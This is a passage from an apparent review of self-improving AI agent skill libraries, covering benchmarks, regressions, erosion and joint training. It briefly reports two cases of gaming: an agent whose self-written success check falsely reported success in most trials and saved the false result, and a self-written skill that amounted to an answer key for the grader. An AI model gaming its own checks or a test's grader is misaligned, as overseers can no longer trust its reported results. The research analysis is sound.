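The apparent advantage with the two stronger models disappears once the computation is equal. Sesterhenn, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues (2025), in *A Compute-Matched Re-Evaluation of TroVE on MATH*, found the same for TroVE. Its original evaluation reported 20% accuracy, compared with 12% without a library. When the version without a library also generated 15 programs per question, it reached 24%. TroVE reached 22%, or 25% after the researchers fixed an error in how it chose answers. They concluded that the original gain came from extra computation rather than self-correction or self-consistency. Extra computation and self-consistency overlap,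 however, because a majority vote requires generating several answers.

All of these models are old. The original LEGO-Prover results came from versions of GPT-3.5-Turbo, the TroVE experiments used CodeLlama-7B from 2023, and the newest model, o3-mini, dates from January 2025. The tasks were also poorly suited to showing a benefit from libraries. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues suspect that the questions given to TroVE are too diverse, and that standard Python packages already cover what the questions have in common.

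### Frequent reuse in robot control

Robot tasks have more in common, because nearly all of them involve finding and gripping an object. In *SEAR*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) had five newer models write Python programs to control robot arms in 330 simulated tasks. After each task, the system saved code skills and written notes from the best program. A separate judge tested the finished programs from starting positions the agents had not seen.

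The researchers compared agents that inherited a library with agents that started every task without one. A third group, also without a library, made three short attempts in the same total time and kept the best. The table gives success rates for RoboLab, the hardest group of tasks, where each agent had two hours per task. The table omits DeepSeek-v4-flash, whose provider retired it partway through the runs with a library.

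| Model | Three short attempts, no library (%) | One long session, no library (%) | One long session, own library (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 57.1 | 61.9 | 68.0 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 48.5 | 46.9 | 42.4 |
| Kimi-k3 | 6.4 | 30.1 | 51.9 |
| Gemini-3.6-flash | 21.1 | 18.3 | 20.3 |

Agents often reused skills directly. On the first half of RoboLab, Opus imported 202 different skills a total of 660 times over three runs. The other models reused between 26 and 126 skills. The most-used tenth of skills accounted for 40 to 68% of uses. One skill, for gripping a bowl by its rim, appeared in 66 later programs. Each of Opus's libraries held more than 300 skills by the end of RoboLab, but a typical program imported five.

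Some general skills also transferred to a different simulator, but solutions to particular tasks didn't. Opus and Kimi-k3 had written general routines for gripping and for moving the arm in earlier tasks that ran in MuJoCo. RoboLab runs in Isaac Sim, and 52% of Opus's programs and 42% of Kimi-k3's programs for it imported these routines. GPT-5.6-sol made only three such imports, and the other two models made none.

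In its first seven RoboLab tasks, Kimi-k3 scored 26 points lower with its skill library than without it, but from the 28th task on it scored 24 to 35 points higher with the library. The early loss came just after the change of simulator, so older skills may have interfered, though seven tasks are too few to be sure. An experiment as short as the task sequences in *SkillFlow* could have shown only the loss.

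Wang and colleagues also checked how much of the improvement could be luck. They took tasks that an agent had failed completely in two runs without a library. A run with a library had some success on 32.5% of these tasks, compared with 22.5% for a third run without one, so the library accounts for about 10 points of the improvement and the rest would have come from trying again. The comparison equalized time rather than computation, so it doesn't fully answer Berlot-Attwell and colleagues' objection.

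Swapping libraries gives stronger evidence that their contents matter. GPT-5.6-sol solved 46.9% of RoboLab without a library and 42.4% with its own, but 60.6% with one written by Opus and 55.7% with one written by Kimi-k3. Its own library was mostly recipes for locating objects, and the model kept reusing measurements from old tasks after they had failed in new scenes.

A library can also help without direct reuse. DeepSeek-v4-flash gained 18 points from its library on a set of modified household tasks, although only 34% of its programs for those tasks imported library code. Copying from its notes doesn't explain the gain either, because the programs that copied the most scored lower than those that copied nothing.

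Mistakes persist in the same way as useful skills. In one run where Opus had to practice without a judge, it wrote its own test for whether an object was in place. The test reported success in 699 later trials and was wrong in 91% of them. A reported success ended the trial, so Opus usually stopped without trying another grip. It also saved the false result as a fact for later sessions. Opus succeeded 4.6% of the time in this run, compared with 15.5% and 23.6% in two others with the same set-up.

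### Self-written and human-written skills

*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares skills that people wrote with skills that agents wrote for themselves, using 18 combinations of model and agent software on 87 tasks. Human-written skills raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%, and every combination improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 percentage points. These gains probably overstate the benefit of a typical skill, because reviewers rejected proposed tasks on which the skills made no measurable difference.

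Self-written skills lowered the success rate in all three combinations that the researchers tested.

| Agent software and model | No skills (%) | Self-written skills (%) | Human-written skills (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 43.0 | 34.9 | 61.2 |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 46.8 | 35.5 | 66.5 |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0 | 24.5 | 60.8 |

In this experiment, one session read the task and wrote skills for it but was told not to solve it, and a fresh session then attempted the task with those skills. The result shows that agents were bad at writing useful procedures in advance, but it is little evidence about skills that an agent saves after finishing a task, as in Voyager or SEAR. The size of the loss is also uncertain, because Jiang and colleagues cite an earlier version of the benchmark in which self-written skills reduced success by only 1.3 points on average.

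Li and colleagues read some of the records to find out what went wrong. In 10 of 12 runs with Codex or Gemini CLI, the second session never opened or mentioned the skills. In Claude Code, both sessions shared one trial, so writing the skills could use up the time for solving the task. Some skills also presented errors as fact. One stated that a 3D scan used millimeters and converted the units, which made the calculated mass wrong by a factor of a thousand. The benchmark's maintainers later changed the test to also accept this reading, which weakens the example. The clearest success was a skill that listed the exact page elements the test would check, which made it an answer key rather than a reusable procedure.

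### The tasks that skills break

Average improvements can hide many regressions. Tank and Nama (2026), in *The Regression Tax*, ran three agents on 486 office tasks, first without skills and then with each of three libraries. They built the libraries from the agents' failures. A model identified recurring errors in the first runs, and three skill-writing procedures turned its findings into skills. Across all comparisons there were 553 gains and 324 regressions, so the regressions canceled 59% of the gains.

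Each agent attempted each task only once per condition, and some of these changes would have occurred without any skills. In SEAR, even a repeat run without a library often scored below the average of the two runs before it. The agents were also tested on the same tasks the skills were derived from, so the gains are little evidence of how much skills help on new tasks. Only three of the 18 changes were statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. All three were for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on spreadsheets, where the libraries raised its success rate by 11 or 12 points.

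Tank and Nama classified the 81 regressions on questions about US Treasury documents and attributed 59 to what they call grounding displacement, in which the agent had read the right information without skills but followed a skill to the wrong information. One question asked how much public-works spending differed between 1934 and 1946. Without skills, the agent found the figures 549 and 407 and correctly answered 142. With skills, it also subtracted correctly, but it read 949 for 1934 and answered 542.

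The researchers attributed another 14 regressions to skills that the agent never opened. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly calculated an average customs-duty rate of 37.7% without skills. With any of the three libraries installed, it answered 38.8% without opening a skill. Two of the skill descriptions in its prompt contained the words "revised" and "customs", which may have led it to use different figures. If so, a library can change an agent's behavior even when measured skill use is zero.

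Skill descriptions may also help, even when the agent doesn't open the skills. MiniMax-M2.7 opened a skill in only 5 to 14% of the spreadsheet tasks, and at least 84% of its gains came in tasks where it opened none. But many of these gains could be chance, because with two of the three libraries it had nearly as many regressions as gains. One author assigned all the labels, and the experiment didn't vary the descriptions separately. Tank and Nama recommend comparing no library, descriptions only, and descriptions with the full skills available.

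### Whether agents follow what they have stored

An agent may open a skill and succeed without being influenced by its instructions. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* by tampering with stored experience. They studied four agent systems with 13 language models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Three systems give the agent both complete records of past tasks and short lessons drawn from them, and the fourth, ReasoningBank, gives only the lessons.

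The researchers altered complete task records by deleting the contents, shuffling the steps, or substituting records of unrelated tasks. Deleting the contents or substituting unrelated records clearly lowered success on most tasks. The researchers also altered short lessons by deleting the text, changing important details, inserting irrelevant advice, or replacing everything with meaningless characters. Most of these changes to the lessons made little difference.

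On website tasks, removing ReasoningBank's lessons lowered its success rate, but replacing them with meaningless characters hardly did. A test with and without the lessons would therefore have shown a benefit, even though that benefit hardly depended on their content. Zhao and colleagues give three reasons why agents might ignore stored lessons: many are too vague to guide an action, models give more weight to the immediate context, and models can already do some tasks without them.

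These results measure only task success, so they don't rule out changes in the agent's behavior. An agent might follow a corrupted lesson, take a different route and still finish the task. Many skills that agents write are also more specific than these lessons, and a program that calls a corrupted code skill will run the corrupted code.

### When reuse is real

Libraries help most when a model can do a task sometimes but not reliably. Wang and colleagues compared the five models on each of their five groups of tasks. Where a model already succeeded more than 80% of the time, its library added 0.9 points on average. Where it succeeded between 30 and 80% of the time, the library added 12 points, and below 30% it added 3. A very weak model may have nothing worth saving. The researchers withdrew one such model, Inkling-small, whose three libraries contained zero, two and six skills after 47 tasks.

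The skill also has to contain something that later tasks need and the model doesn't already know. A function that tests for prime numbers fails the second condition, because a model can easily rewrite it or import a standard one. A gripping routine adjusted to a particular robot meets both conditions. In SkillsBench, human-written skills helped more in natural science (28.8 points) than in software engineering (11.6 points). Li and colleagues suggest this is because models have seen less of the specialized scientific procedures in training.

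Testing skills before saving them may also increase reuse. *Skill-Pro* (Mi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives each written skill a starting condition, a procedure and a stopping condition, much like the options in reinforcement learning. When the system revises a skill, it uses records of past runs to calculate how the new wording would have changed the probability of each action. It then uses these changes and the rewards that followed to decide whether to accept the revision. Mi and colleagues report more reuse and better performance than with competing memory systems, including on new tasks and with other agents.

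By these criteria, the "deploy to staging" page is a good candidate for real reuse. A team may deploy every week, and no model can learn from its training which script prepares that team's database.

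## Specialization to past tasks and loss of older abilities

The "deploy to staging" page saves work as long as the team deploys to similar servers. If the team's work changes, the page can distract the agent or lead it to treat a different job as a deployment. *Specialization* is a fit to past tasks, or to one library, that lowers performance elsewhere. It can develop even if every skill is correct, because past tasks are usually an update rule's only evidence about future ones.

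### When future tasks differ from past ones

Suppose an agent has finished 100 tasks, 90 of type A and 10 of type B. It has room for one more skill and two candidates, each of which saves 4 steps on every task of its own type. On the past tasks, they would have saved:

Skill A: 90 × 4 = 360 steps

Skill B: 10 × 4 = 40 steps

A rule that minimizes description length therefore picks skill A. But suppose that the next 100 tasks include only 20 of type A and 80 of type B:

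Skill A: 20 × 4 = 80 steps

Skill B: 80 × 4 = 320 steps

The agent still saves 80 steps, so the choice is disappointing but harmless unless skill A also slows other work. If the skill wastes one step on each task of type B, the 80 wasted steps cancel the saving. On the past tasks, the same flaw would have reduced the saving from 360 steps to 350, which a developer could easily overlook.

With unlimited room, compression would keep both skills, as long as each took less space to store than 40 steps. The skills compete because the agent's library is capped, its prompt has room for only a few skills, or its model performs worse with long lists.

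An agent can't know its future tasks, but it could estimate them. Let r be the probability that the next 100 tasks have the old mix rather than the new one. The expected savings are

Skill A: 360r + 80(1 − r)

Skill B: 40r + 320(1 − r)

and skill A is better if r is greater than 3/7, or about 0.43. Preparing for the past is therefore reasonable unless the agent has fairly good evidence of a change.

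### Do people save for future tasks?

*Prospective Compression in Human Abstraction Learning* describes an experiment on whether people anticipate future tasks when they decide what to save. In ordinary compression, a learner chooses the set of abstractions H with the highest utility

U(H, P) = Σ_h |h| × occ(h, P)

where P is the set of programs that solve the tasks so far, |h| is the size of an abstraction, and occ(h, P) is the number of programs that contain it, not counting appearances inside another saved abstraction. A forward-looking learner instead maximizes the expected value

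E[U(H, P*)]

where P* contains the solutions to all tasks, including those still to come. The expectation is over what the learner believes about future tasks, given the ones it has seen. Neither formula subtracts the size of the library, so the number of abstractions has to be limited separately.

P* also includes the past solutions. In the example with types A and B, skill A saves 360 + 80 = 440 steps over all 200 tasks and skill B saves 40 + 320 = 360, so even a learner that knew the future perfectly would choose skill A under this objective. An agent that will never repeat its old tasks should count only the future ones.

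In the experiment, 60 people built two-color patterns on a 10 × 10 grid from a few basic shapes and seven operations, such as adding, subtracting and reflecting. They could save any intermediate pattern and reuse it later. Half of them worked through an *extension sequence* of 14 patterns, each made by combining an earlier pattern with a basic shape. Compressing past solutions works well for this sequence. The other half worked through a *shared-piece sequence* of 16 patterns in groups of four. The patterns in each group combined the same hidden piece with a basic shape in four different ways. No pattern offered a shortcut to another in its group, so recognizing the hidden piece was more useful than saving finished patterns.

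The researchers compared people with six computer models:

- a search with no library
- a learner that saved the pieces that best compressed past solutions
- a learner that saved every finished pattern
- a learner that saved random steps from its solutions
- GPT-5.2, writing programs with access to its saved functions
- GPT-5.2 with the history of earlier tasks as well

Three of the models each failed to finish at least one of the two sequences. The model with no library ran out of computation at the seventh pattern of the extension sequence and the ninth of the shared-piece sequence. The model that saved every finished pattern completed the extension sequence but failed from the ninth pattern of the shared-piece sequence onward. The model that saved random steps failed on the last four patterns of the extension sequence.

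People built 92.4% of the patterns correctly in the extension sequence and 81.9% in the shared-piece sequence. They needed about 3.9 and 4.5 steps per pattern, compared with 8.6 and 9.6 without saved pieces. To compare libraries, the researchers took the pieces that participants saved most often and calculated how much these would compress the whole sequence, including patterns they had not yet seen. In the extension sequence, people and the compression learner both came close to the best library possible with hindsight. In the shared-piece sequence, people again came close, but the compression learner did worse. People's libraries were better than either GPT-5.2 model's in both sequences.

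The results are good evidence that compressing past solutions doesn't fully explain what people save, but weaker evidence that people forecast. Pooling the choices of 30 people removes individual mistakes, an advantage the compression learner didn't have. People might also like the kinds of shapes the researchers chose as hidden pieces. The GPT-5.2 models were meant to account for such preferences, but the models may not share all of them.

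The study also doesn't show whether agents would benefit from forecasting future tasks. It didn't include a learner that predicts them, and it used GPT-5.2 at a low reasoning setting as a stand-in for human preferences, not as an agent in a long deployment. A deployed agent would also have to predict its tasks from much messier evidence than groups of four related patterns.

### Learning within one kind of task

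*SkillFlow* tests agents under favorable conditions, where future tasks resemble past ones. Each of its 20 task families applies one workflow in different settings. In one family, the agent writes restocking plans for categories such as bakery goods, beauty products and frozen meals. For each one, it must read the stock and delivery data, remove invalid rows, calculate when each product will run short, and list what to do about it.

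After each task, the model receives a record of its work and a description of what the automatic checker found missing or wrong. It can then add, revise or delete skills before the next task. The tasks within the family get progressively harder. The table compares agents using this procedure with the same agents working without skills on all 166 tasks.

| Model | No skills (%) | Own skills (%) | Change in tasks solved | Skills per family | Tasks using a skill (%) |
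|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62.7 | 71.1 | +14 | 1.05 | 46 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 28.3 | 34.9 | +11 | 2.5 | 33 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 49.4 | 55.4 | +10 | 2.55 | 73 |
| GPT-5.4 | 33.1 | 36.7 | +6 | 1.05 | 81 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 58.4 | 60.8 | +4 | 1.5 | 61 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 55.4 | 56.0 | +1 | 1.5 | 67 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 56.6 | 56.6 | 0 | 2.55 | 53 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 37.3 | 36.7 | −1 | 4.6 | 51 |
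| Qwen-Coder-Next | 45.2 | 44.6 | −1 | 5.45 | 12 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 24.7 | 24.1 | −1 | 5.2 | 67 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 52.4 | 46.4 | −10 | 1.1 | 85 |

Five of the eleven models changed by at most one task, which is no real difference. GPT-5.3 Codex used its skills more often than any other model and had the largest loss. The researchers also tested Claude Opus 4.6 with its complete earlier history in place of skills. The paper gives two different results for this test, 51.04% and 47.41%, but both are well below the 62.65% the model reached with neither history nor skills. The gain from skills therefore didn't come simply from having more information about earlier tasks.

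Once a model had saved a wrong procedure, it often repeated the error in later tasks from the same family. Most models could write a skill, but they differed in whether they could recognize a bad one and repair it. Claude Opus 4.6 was the best at finding and repairing bad skills. In some spreadsheet tasks, for example, it failed because of cached values (the stored results of formulas), then corrected its skill and used the corrected version later.

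The table only partly supports the researchers' preference for one repeatedly revised skill over many narrow ones. None of the three models with the most skills per family gained, and Claude Opus 4.6 gained the most with about one. But GPT-5.3 Codex also had about one skill per family and gained less. Each revision probably matters more when there is only one skill, because it can help or harm every later task.

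The researchers empty the library before each new task family to keep retrieval problems out of the results, and the agent never repeats a task. SkillFlow therefore measures how well an agent adapts to one kind of work, but not whether restocking skills interfere with, say, fraud detection, or whether a skill revised for the eighth task would still work on the first.

### How reasonable edits make a skill worse

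A skill can deteriorate even if the system tests every edit. In *SKILL-KD*, a weaker "student" model attempts a task, and if it fails, a stronger "teacher" model attempts it too. A third agent turns the difference between the two attempts into a written rule. The student then tries again with the rule, and the system considers saving the rule only if the student now succeeds. The researchers tested this system with and without letting the editing agent look up earlier edits and the tasks that had led to them. Without that access, the agent's edits went wrong in three ways.

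Some edits fitted a rule to the latest case. A rule about reading numbers from documents at first preserved units, as in "10 mg". A later edit made it drop units stated in the question, such as "kg" or "%", and another changed it again for currency. Each edit was reasonable for its own task but changed which units the rule kept without regard to earlier cases. When the agent had access to the history, it wrote two stable rules, one for leaving out units or symbols stated in the question and one for keeping currency symbols found in the document.

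Other edits caused bloat. On spreadsheet tasks, the version without history accumulated 50 rules, some about particular cells such as P6:Q6. The cell-specific rules recorded real failures, but a future spreadsheet is unlikely to have the same problem in the same cells. The version with history needed only six rules, covering general operations such as looking up values and cleaning numbers.

Some edits overwrote useful instructions. For example, the spreadsheet skill's rule for bonus calculation became weaker when a later edit shifted it toward a general instruction to write executable code instead of pseudo-code. When the history was available, the agent kept the two instructions separate.

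The student averaged 66.8% across five benchmarks with the full system and 58.7% without the edit history. On spreadsheets, it scored 24.3% with the history and 14.6% without it, though even the bloated library was better than no skills (9.3%). On mathematics questions, it scored 54.8% with the history and 27.4% without it. Bloat can't explain the gap in mathematics, because those libraries had only four and five rules. The wording of the rules may have mattered a great deal, but each score comes from a single run, so chance may also have contributed.

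### Rewriting without feedback

A skill can also lose useful content when the agent has no new tasks. In *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) had six models rewrite expert-written skills 30 times in a row. The models had to find problems and improve the text but received no tasks, results or judgments. Each model then used its own rewritten skills. On SkillsBench, the average success rate was 7.1 points lower after the first rewrite and 14.6 points lower after the thirtieth. In a test of medical calculations, accuracy fell from 89.7% to 78.7%, below the 81.1% models achieved with no skill.

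To find out what the models had removed, the researchers asked each one to write ten skills on the same topic without seeing the expert's version. They then split the expert's text into small items, such as paragraphs and list entries, and checked which ones also appeared in the model's own skills. Items that appeared in all ten survived 30 rewrites 84.2% of the time, compared with 23.1% for items that appeared in none. Rewriting therefore made the skills more like what the model would have written on its own.

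Guo and colleagues also found that restoring the lost items that the model never wrote by itself recovered most of the lost performance on SkillsBench, about twice as much as restoring the other lost items. This is stronger evidence than the survival rates alone, because it shows that the missing content affected the agents' performance. In a further experiment, the researchers left the expert's text unchanged but marked these items and asked the agent to carry them into its plan, which raised the success rate on SkillsBench by an average of 4.8 points.

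These results are a warning for products that tidy their libraries automatically. OpenClaw's daily condensing of a long skill is a similar rewrite if nothing tests the result. The experiment used skills written by human experts, but an agent's own discoveries are probably vulnerable too. A model would not know the name of a team's database script from general knowledge, so it may treat the name as an unimportant detail in a later rewrite.

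### Erosion of older abilities

*Erosion* is the fall in performance on older tasks after a library update. Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?*, give a formal definition. Let E_i(L) be the agent's expected loss (a measure of error) on the i-th kind of task when it has library L. The loss on all older kinds of task together is

E_old(L) = Σ_i α_i E_i(L)

where the weights α_i add up to 1 and express how much each kind matters. An update from L_(t−1) to L_t causes erosion if

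E_old(L_t) > E_old(L_(t−1))

Because this measure is an average, an improvement on one old kind of task can hide a loss on another. If an update makes the agent 12 points better at geometry and 10 points worse at algebra, that counts as no erosion when the two are weighted equally.

The paper also includes a calculation of when learning something new damages something old. Suppose no small change could improve the agent on its old tasks. If it now takes a small step of size η to reduce its loss on new tasks, its loss on the old ones rises by approximately

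(η²/2) gᵀHg

where g is the gradient of the new tasks' loss, and H describes how sharply the old tasks' loss curves in each direction. The damage depends on the size of the step and on whether it goes in a direction to which the old tasks are sensitive. This reasoning suits the parameters of a neural network, which can change by tiny amounts. For a skill library it is only an analogy, because deleting a skill is not a small step.

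Yu and colleagues tested whether an agent with a skill library loses older abilities as it learns new ones. They trained the agent on 500 algebra problems, then 500 in geometry, then 500 in number theory. A language model wrote new skills based on the agent's failures. The library could hold 30 skills, and when it was full, the system deleted the least-used ones. During the number theory training, the agent used its geometry skills less, and the system began to delete them. With GPT-4o mini, accuracy on algebra fell as the agent trained on the later subjects.

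The proposed remedy checks new skills against a record of what the agent could already do, merges related skills to free up space, and protects skills that were often useful in the past. The table gives the percentage of test problems solved at the end of the sequence.

| Model and update rule | Algebra | Geometry | Number theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano, ordinary rule | 84.3 | 58.9 | 85.4 |
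| GPT-5 nano, remedy | 85.9 | 59.3 | 87.8 |
| GPT-4o mini, ordinary rule | 82.6 | 50.8 | 73.5 |
| GPT-4o mini, remedy | 84.4 | 51.1 | 76.1 |

The remedy did better in all six comparisons, but by no more than 2.6 points. With at most 1,000 test problems per subject, chance could easily produce differences of this size. The largest improvements were in number theory, the most recent subject, which is odd for a remedy against forgetting. The remedy may simply have produced a better library overall.

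Yu and colleagues compared an agent's performance before and after it updated its stored strategy notes, which resemble short written skills. When the agent updated its notes for a new subject, average accuracy on older subjects fell from 83.9% to 81.6%, but only to 83.3% when the system protected notes with a good record. In the paper's best-known result, the remedy raised performance on simple tasks from 41.8% to 52.8%, but those agents rewrote their workflows, not their skills. Erosion from skill updates looks real but small in these experiments, which used small models and short sequences.

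### What more rounds of feedback achieve

A common precaution is to test each revision on a fixed set of tasks and reject it if the score falls. Liu, Su and colleagues (*Rethinking Self-Evolving Agent Skills*, 2026) studied how well this works over up to ten rounds, using three models and five benchmarks. Each run revised a single skill, not a whole library. In each round, the model tried about 40 training tasks and proposed up to four edits. The system kept the revised skill if its score on separate validation tasks didn't fall, and saved it as the best version if the score rose. Depending on the run, the model learned from its successes, its failures, or both.

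Only 55 of 388 revisions set a new best validation score. Of these, 38 came in the first four rounds, where about 23% of revisions set a new best, compared with 8% in later rounds. But stopping after four rounds would have missed many of the best skills. The researchers selected one final skill for each of 14 combinations of model and benchmark. Three were the original skill, five came from rounds 1 to 4, and six came from rounds 6 to 9. In one run, seven revisions in a row failed to beat the best score before one in round 9 did.

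All 11 revised skills that the researchers selected came from runs in which the model learned from failures alone or from both failures and successes. A model that learns from only a few successes can turn a coincidence into a rule. Given eight successful attempts at multiple-choice mathematics questions, DeepSeek V4-Pro revised the skill to require answering with the full text of an option instead of its letter. The validation score fell from 40.0% to 11.4%, and the system rejected the revision.

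Even a revision that passes validation can make an agent worse. GPT-5.5's best skill for the mathematics questions raised the validation score from 51.4% to 57.1% but lowered the main test score from 49.1% to 42.5%. The system chose the skill because the agent answered 20 of the 35 validation questions correctly with it, up from 18. The more revisions a system tries on such a small set, the more likely it is that one will do well by luck. Still, nine of the 11 selected skills improved the main test score.

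*Skill-V* (2026) applies a similar precaution to a whole library. It writes each skill as a testable claim and revises the conditions for using the skill when experience in the environment contradicts that claim. Each update must also pass a check for regressions, which can protect an older ability only if the evidence covers it. The system outperformed earlier methods on simulated household tasks and online shopping while keeping its library small.

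### Useful and unwanted specialization

Whether specialization is worthwhile depends on how often the agent will face the tasks that it makes worse. Suppose a skill raises the success rate by g points on its own kind of task and lowers it by l points on all others. If a fraction f of future tasks are of its own kind, the skill helps overall when

f × g > (1 − f) × l

or f > l / (g + l). A skill that gains 30 points on its own tasks and loses 10 on others is useful if more than a quarter of future tasks are its own kind. This assumes that all failures are equally bad, so a skill that sometimes damages a database would need a much stronger case.

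GPT-5.5's spreadsheet skill is a good example of useful specialization. The original skill often led the agent to write formulas but leave the required cells without values. The revised skill included instructions to write the values, reopen the file and check the cells. The agent's test score rose from 50.2% to 85.8%. With the original skill, the score reached only 54.8% even when a task counted as solved if any of several attempts succeeded. On the spreadsheet tasks that differed most, which had new files and a different task type or difficulty, the revised skill still helped, but only by 2.9 points.

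A test on similar tasks can't show whether a skill does damage elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues, for example, drew their learning and test problems from the same collection of short Python exercises. Their library suited those exercises, but a developer would need other tests to find out how it affects different work. The developer would also need to test older tasks, because an agent can improve at its current work while losing abilities it learned earlier.

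Making every skill more general is not a solution, because the expert content that Guo and colleagues' models deleted was often the most valuable. The name of a database script and a repair for cells P6:Q6 are equally specific, but the team will need the script again and will probably never see that spreadsheet problem again. A skill can keep its specific instructions and do less harm elsewhere if it states where they apply. If the "deploy to staging" page names the services whose databases the team owns, the agent can still run the script for the web shop and has a reason not to run it for unlisted services.

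## When the model is trained together with its library

Joint training allows specialization to build up in the model as well as the library, whereas with a fixed base model it can build up only in the library. The training system adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior) so that the model solves more tasks with the current library. It then changes the library to suit the current model, and repeats both steps many times. This produces a trained model and a final library that are matched to each other. After deployment, the model usually stays fixed while the library continues to change.

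*EvolveR* (2025), an early example, froze the model while turning past runs into written principles, then trained the model on new runs that used those principles. More recent methods connect the two steps more closely.

### SkillRL

*SkillRL* (Xia, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trains Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on several kinds of task, including ALFWorld, a text game about household jobs such as heating an apple and putting it on a table. Before this training, the model attempts the tasks, and a stronger "teacher" model, OpenAI's o3, turns its successes into skills and its failures into short lessons. The first ALFWorld library has 55 written skills. Twelve are general, such as taking a needed object as soon as it is within reach, and the agent sees these in every task. The other 43 apply to particular kinds of task, and the agent retrieves at most six of them for each task.

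The teacher also writes 7,500 example runs that show how to use the skills, and the model learns to imitate them. Then reinforcement learning begins. The model attempts each task eight times with the retrieved skills in its prompt. A successful attempt earns 1 and a failed one 0, and the system compares each attempt with the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

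If two of the eight attempts succeed, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each success has an advantage of 1.73, and each failure has an advantage of −0.58. Training makes the actions in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failed attempts less likely, always with this library in the prompt.

Every five training steps, the system tests the model on separate validation tasks. If the model solves less than 40% of the tasks of any one type, the teacher analyzes the failures and writes up to three new skills. The library grew to 100 skills by step 150.

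The trained agent solved 89.9% of the ALFWorld tasks, while the same model trained by reinforcement learning without skills solved 77.6%. With the library frozen at its original 55 skills, the agent solved 84.4%, so later changes to the library added 5.5 points. The teacher's example runs mattered more, because without them the agent solved only 65.2%. The model trained without skills never saw those examples, so the gap between it and the full agent can't be attributed to the library alone. *Agent Skill Evaluation and Evolution* (2026) raises a similar problem with this group of methods, which is that a reward for finishing the task can't be traced to better skills or to a better model.

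### Three other methods

SkillRL's published algorithm adds the teacher's new skills without testing them first. *ReSkill* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2026) builds a test into the training and limits the library to eight skills. When the model attempts a task several times, some attempts use the old library and others use a proposed new one. The version that succeeds more often gradually gets more of the attempts, and after five training steps the system keeps the better one. When the researchers accepted every proposal without this test, success on ALFWorld fell from 89.8% to 62.7%, below the 75.3% of a model trained without skills.

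In *Evolving-RL* (Fan, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a single model both writes and uses the skills. After finishing a task, it writes several candidate skills and tries each on the same set of related tasks. The reward for writing a skill is the average success on those tasks, so a skill that helps only with the original task earns little reward.

*ARISE* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) trains one model to select, write and use skills for mathematics problems. A correct answer earns a reward of 2 if the model used a skill and 1 if it didn't, and a wrong answer earns 0. Suppose all eight attempts at a problem are correct, but only four used a skill. The average reward is 1.5, so the four correct solutions without a skill have a negative advantage, and training makes them less likely. This directly rewards reliance on the library, even for problems the model can solve alone.

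### Why no rewrite should improve the final pair

*Evolving Together, Failing Apart* argues that joint training ties a model's ability to the exact library it trained with. Let J(θ, S) be the success rate of a model with weights θ and library S. In round t, the system can choose from a set of candidate libraries, C_t. The argument assumes an acceptance rule that always keeps the best candidate for the current model:

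J(θ_t, S_t) ≥ J(θ_t, S) for every S in C_t

Now take the final model θ* and its final library S*. Let B(S*) be a set of rewrites of that library, including S* itself. They contain the same skills, and retrieval selects the same ones, but the text of the skills differs. The argument also assumes that the candidates in the last round included every library in B(S*). *Fragility* is the most that the final model can lose from one of these rewrites:

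fragility = J(θ*, S*) − min J(θ*, S′)

where the minimum runs over all libraries S′ in B(S*).

Suppose the final model solves 80% of tasks with S*, 76% with one rewrite and 70% with another. Its fragility is 10 points. No rewrite in the set can raise the success rate above 80%, because all of them were candidates and the acceptance rule would have kept a better one instead of S*. A model that had no part in the selection of S* might do better with one of the rewrites.

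Both assumptions are idealized, as the researchers acknowledge. ReSkill compares two versions of a library at a time, not every possible wording. The paper describes SkillRL as keeping a skill only if it doesn't lower the reward in sampled runs, but Xia and colleagues' published algorithm has no such test.

Even with both assumptions, the result is weaker than the paper's title suggests. It doesn't establish how high the peak is. If the model solved 80% of tasks with every rewrite, its fragility would be zero. The proof also doesn't depend on the weights changing during training, so it would apply equally to a fixed model whose library somebody had selected in the same way. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether joint training makes agents more fragile.

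### What happens when the library changes

The researchers trained agents with the four methods and then changed their libraries in five ways:

- rewording the skills without changing their meaning
- deleting necessary steps or adding irrelevant text
- replacing the recommended strategy with a wrong one
- adding skills, removing some, or mixing versions
- removing the whole library

GPT-4o wrote the new text. For the first three changes, the agent received the same skills as before, so any effect came from the skills' text rather than from retrieval.

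To see how sensitivity developed, the researchers tested saved versions of each model, taken from different points in its training, with the final library and its altered versions. At the start of SkillRL's training on ALFWorld, the model solved 5.2% of tasks with the final library, 12.1% with the misleading version and 21.7% with no library. It couldn't yet use the skills, and having them lowered its success rate. By the end of the analyzed training period, it solved 88.8% with the final library, 77.1% with the misleading version and 73.3% with no library. In five of the six combinations of method and task, at least one of the three text changes became significantly more damaging as training went on. The exception was SkillRL on WebShop, a simulated online shop.

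A model that solves 5% of tasks can lose at most 5 percentage points, so some of this growth is unavoidable. The researchers also calculated the share of its success rate that each model kept, and this generally fell too. They didn't test how much a model of similar ability would lose if it had never trained with a library, so part of the sensitivity may come from relying on written instructions at all, rather than from training with a library.

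The table gives the percentage of tasks that each final pair solved. The last column is the share of the library's benefit that the worst text change removed.

| Method and task | Original library | Reworded | Incomplete | Misleading | No library | Benefit lost (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SkillRL, ALFWorld | 88.8 | 78.6 | 79.3 | 79.5 | 74.5 | 71 |
| SkillRL, WebShop | 52.4 | 51.5 | 47.4 | 51.7 | 45.9 | 77 |
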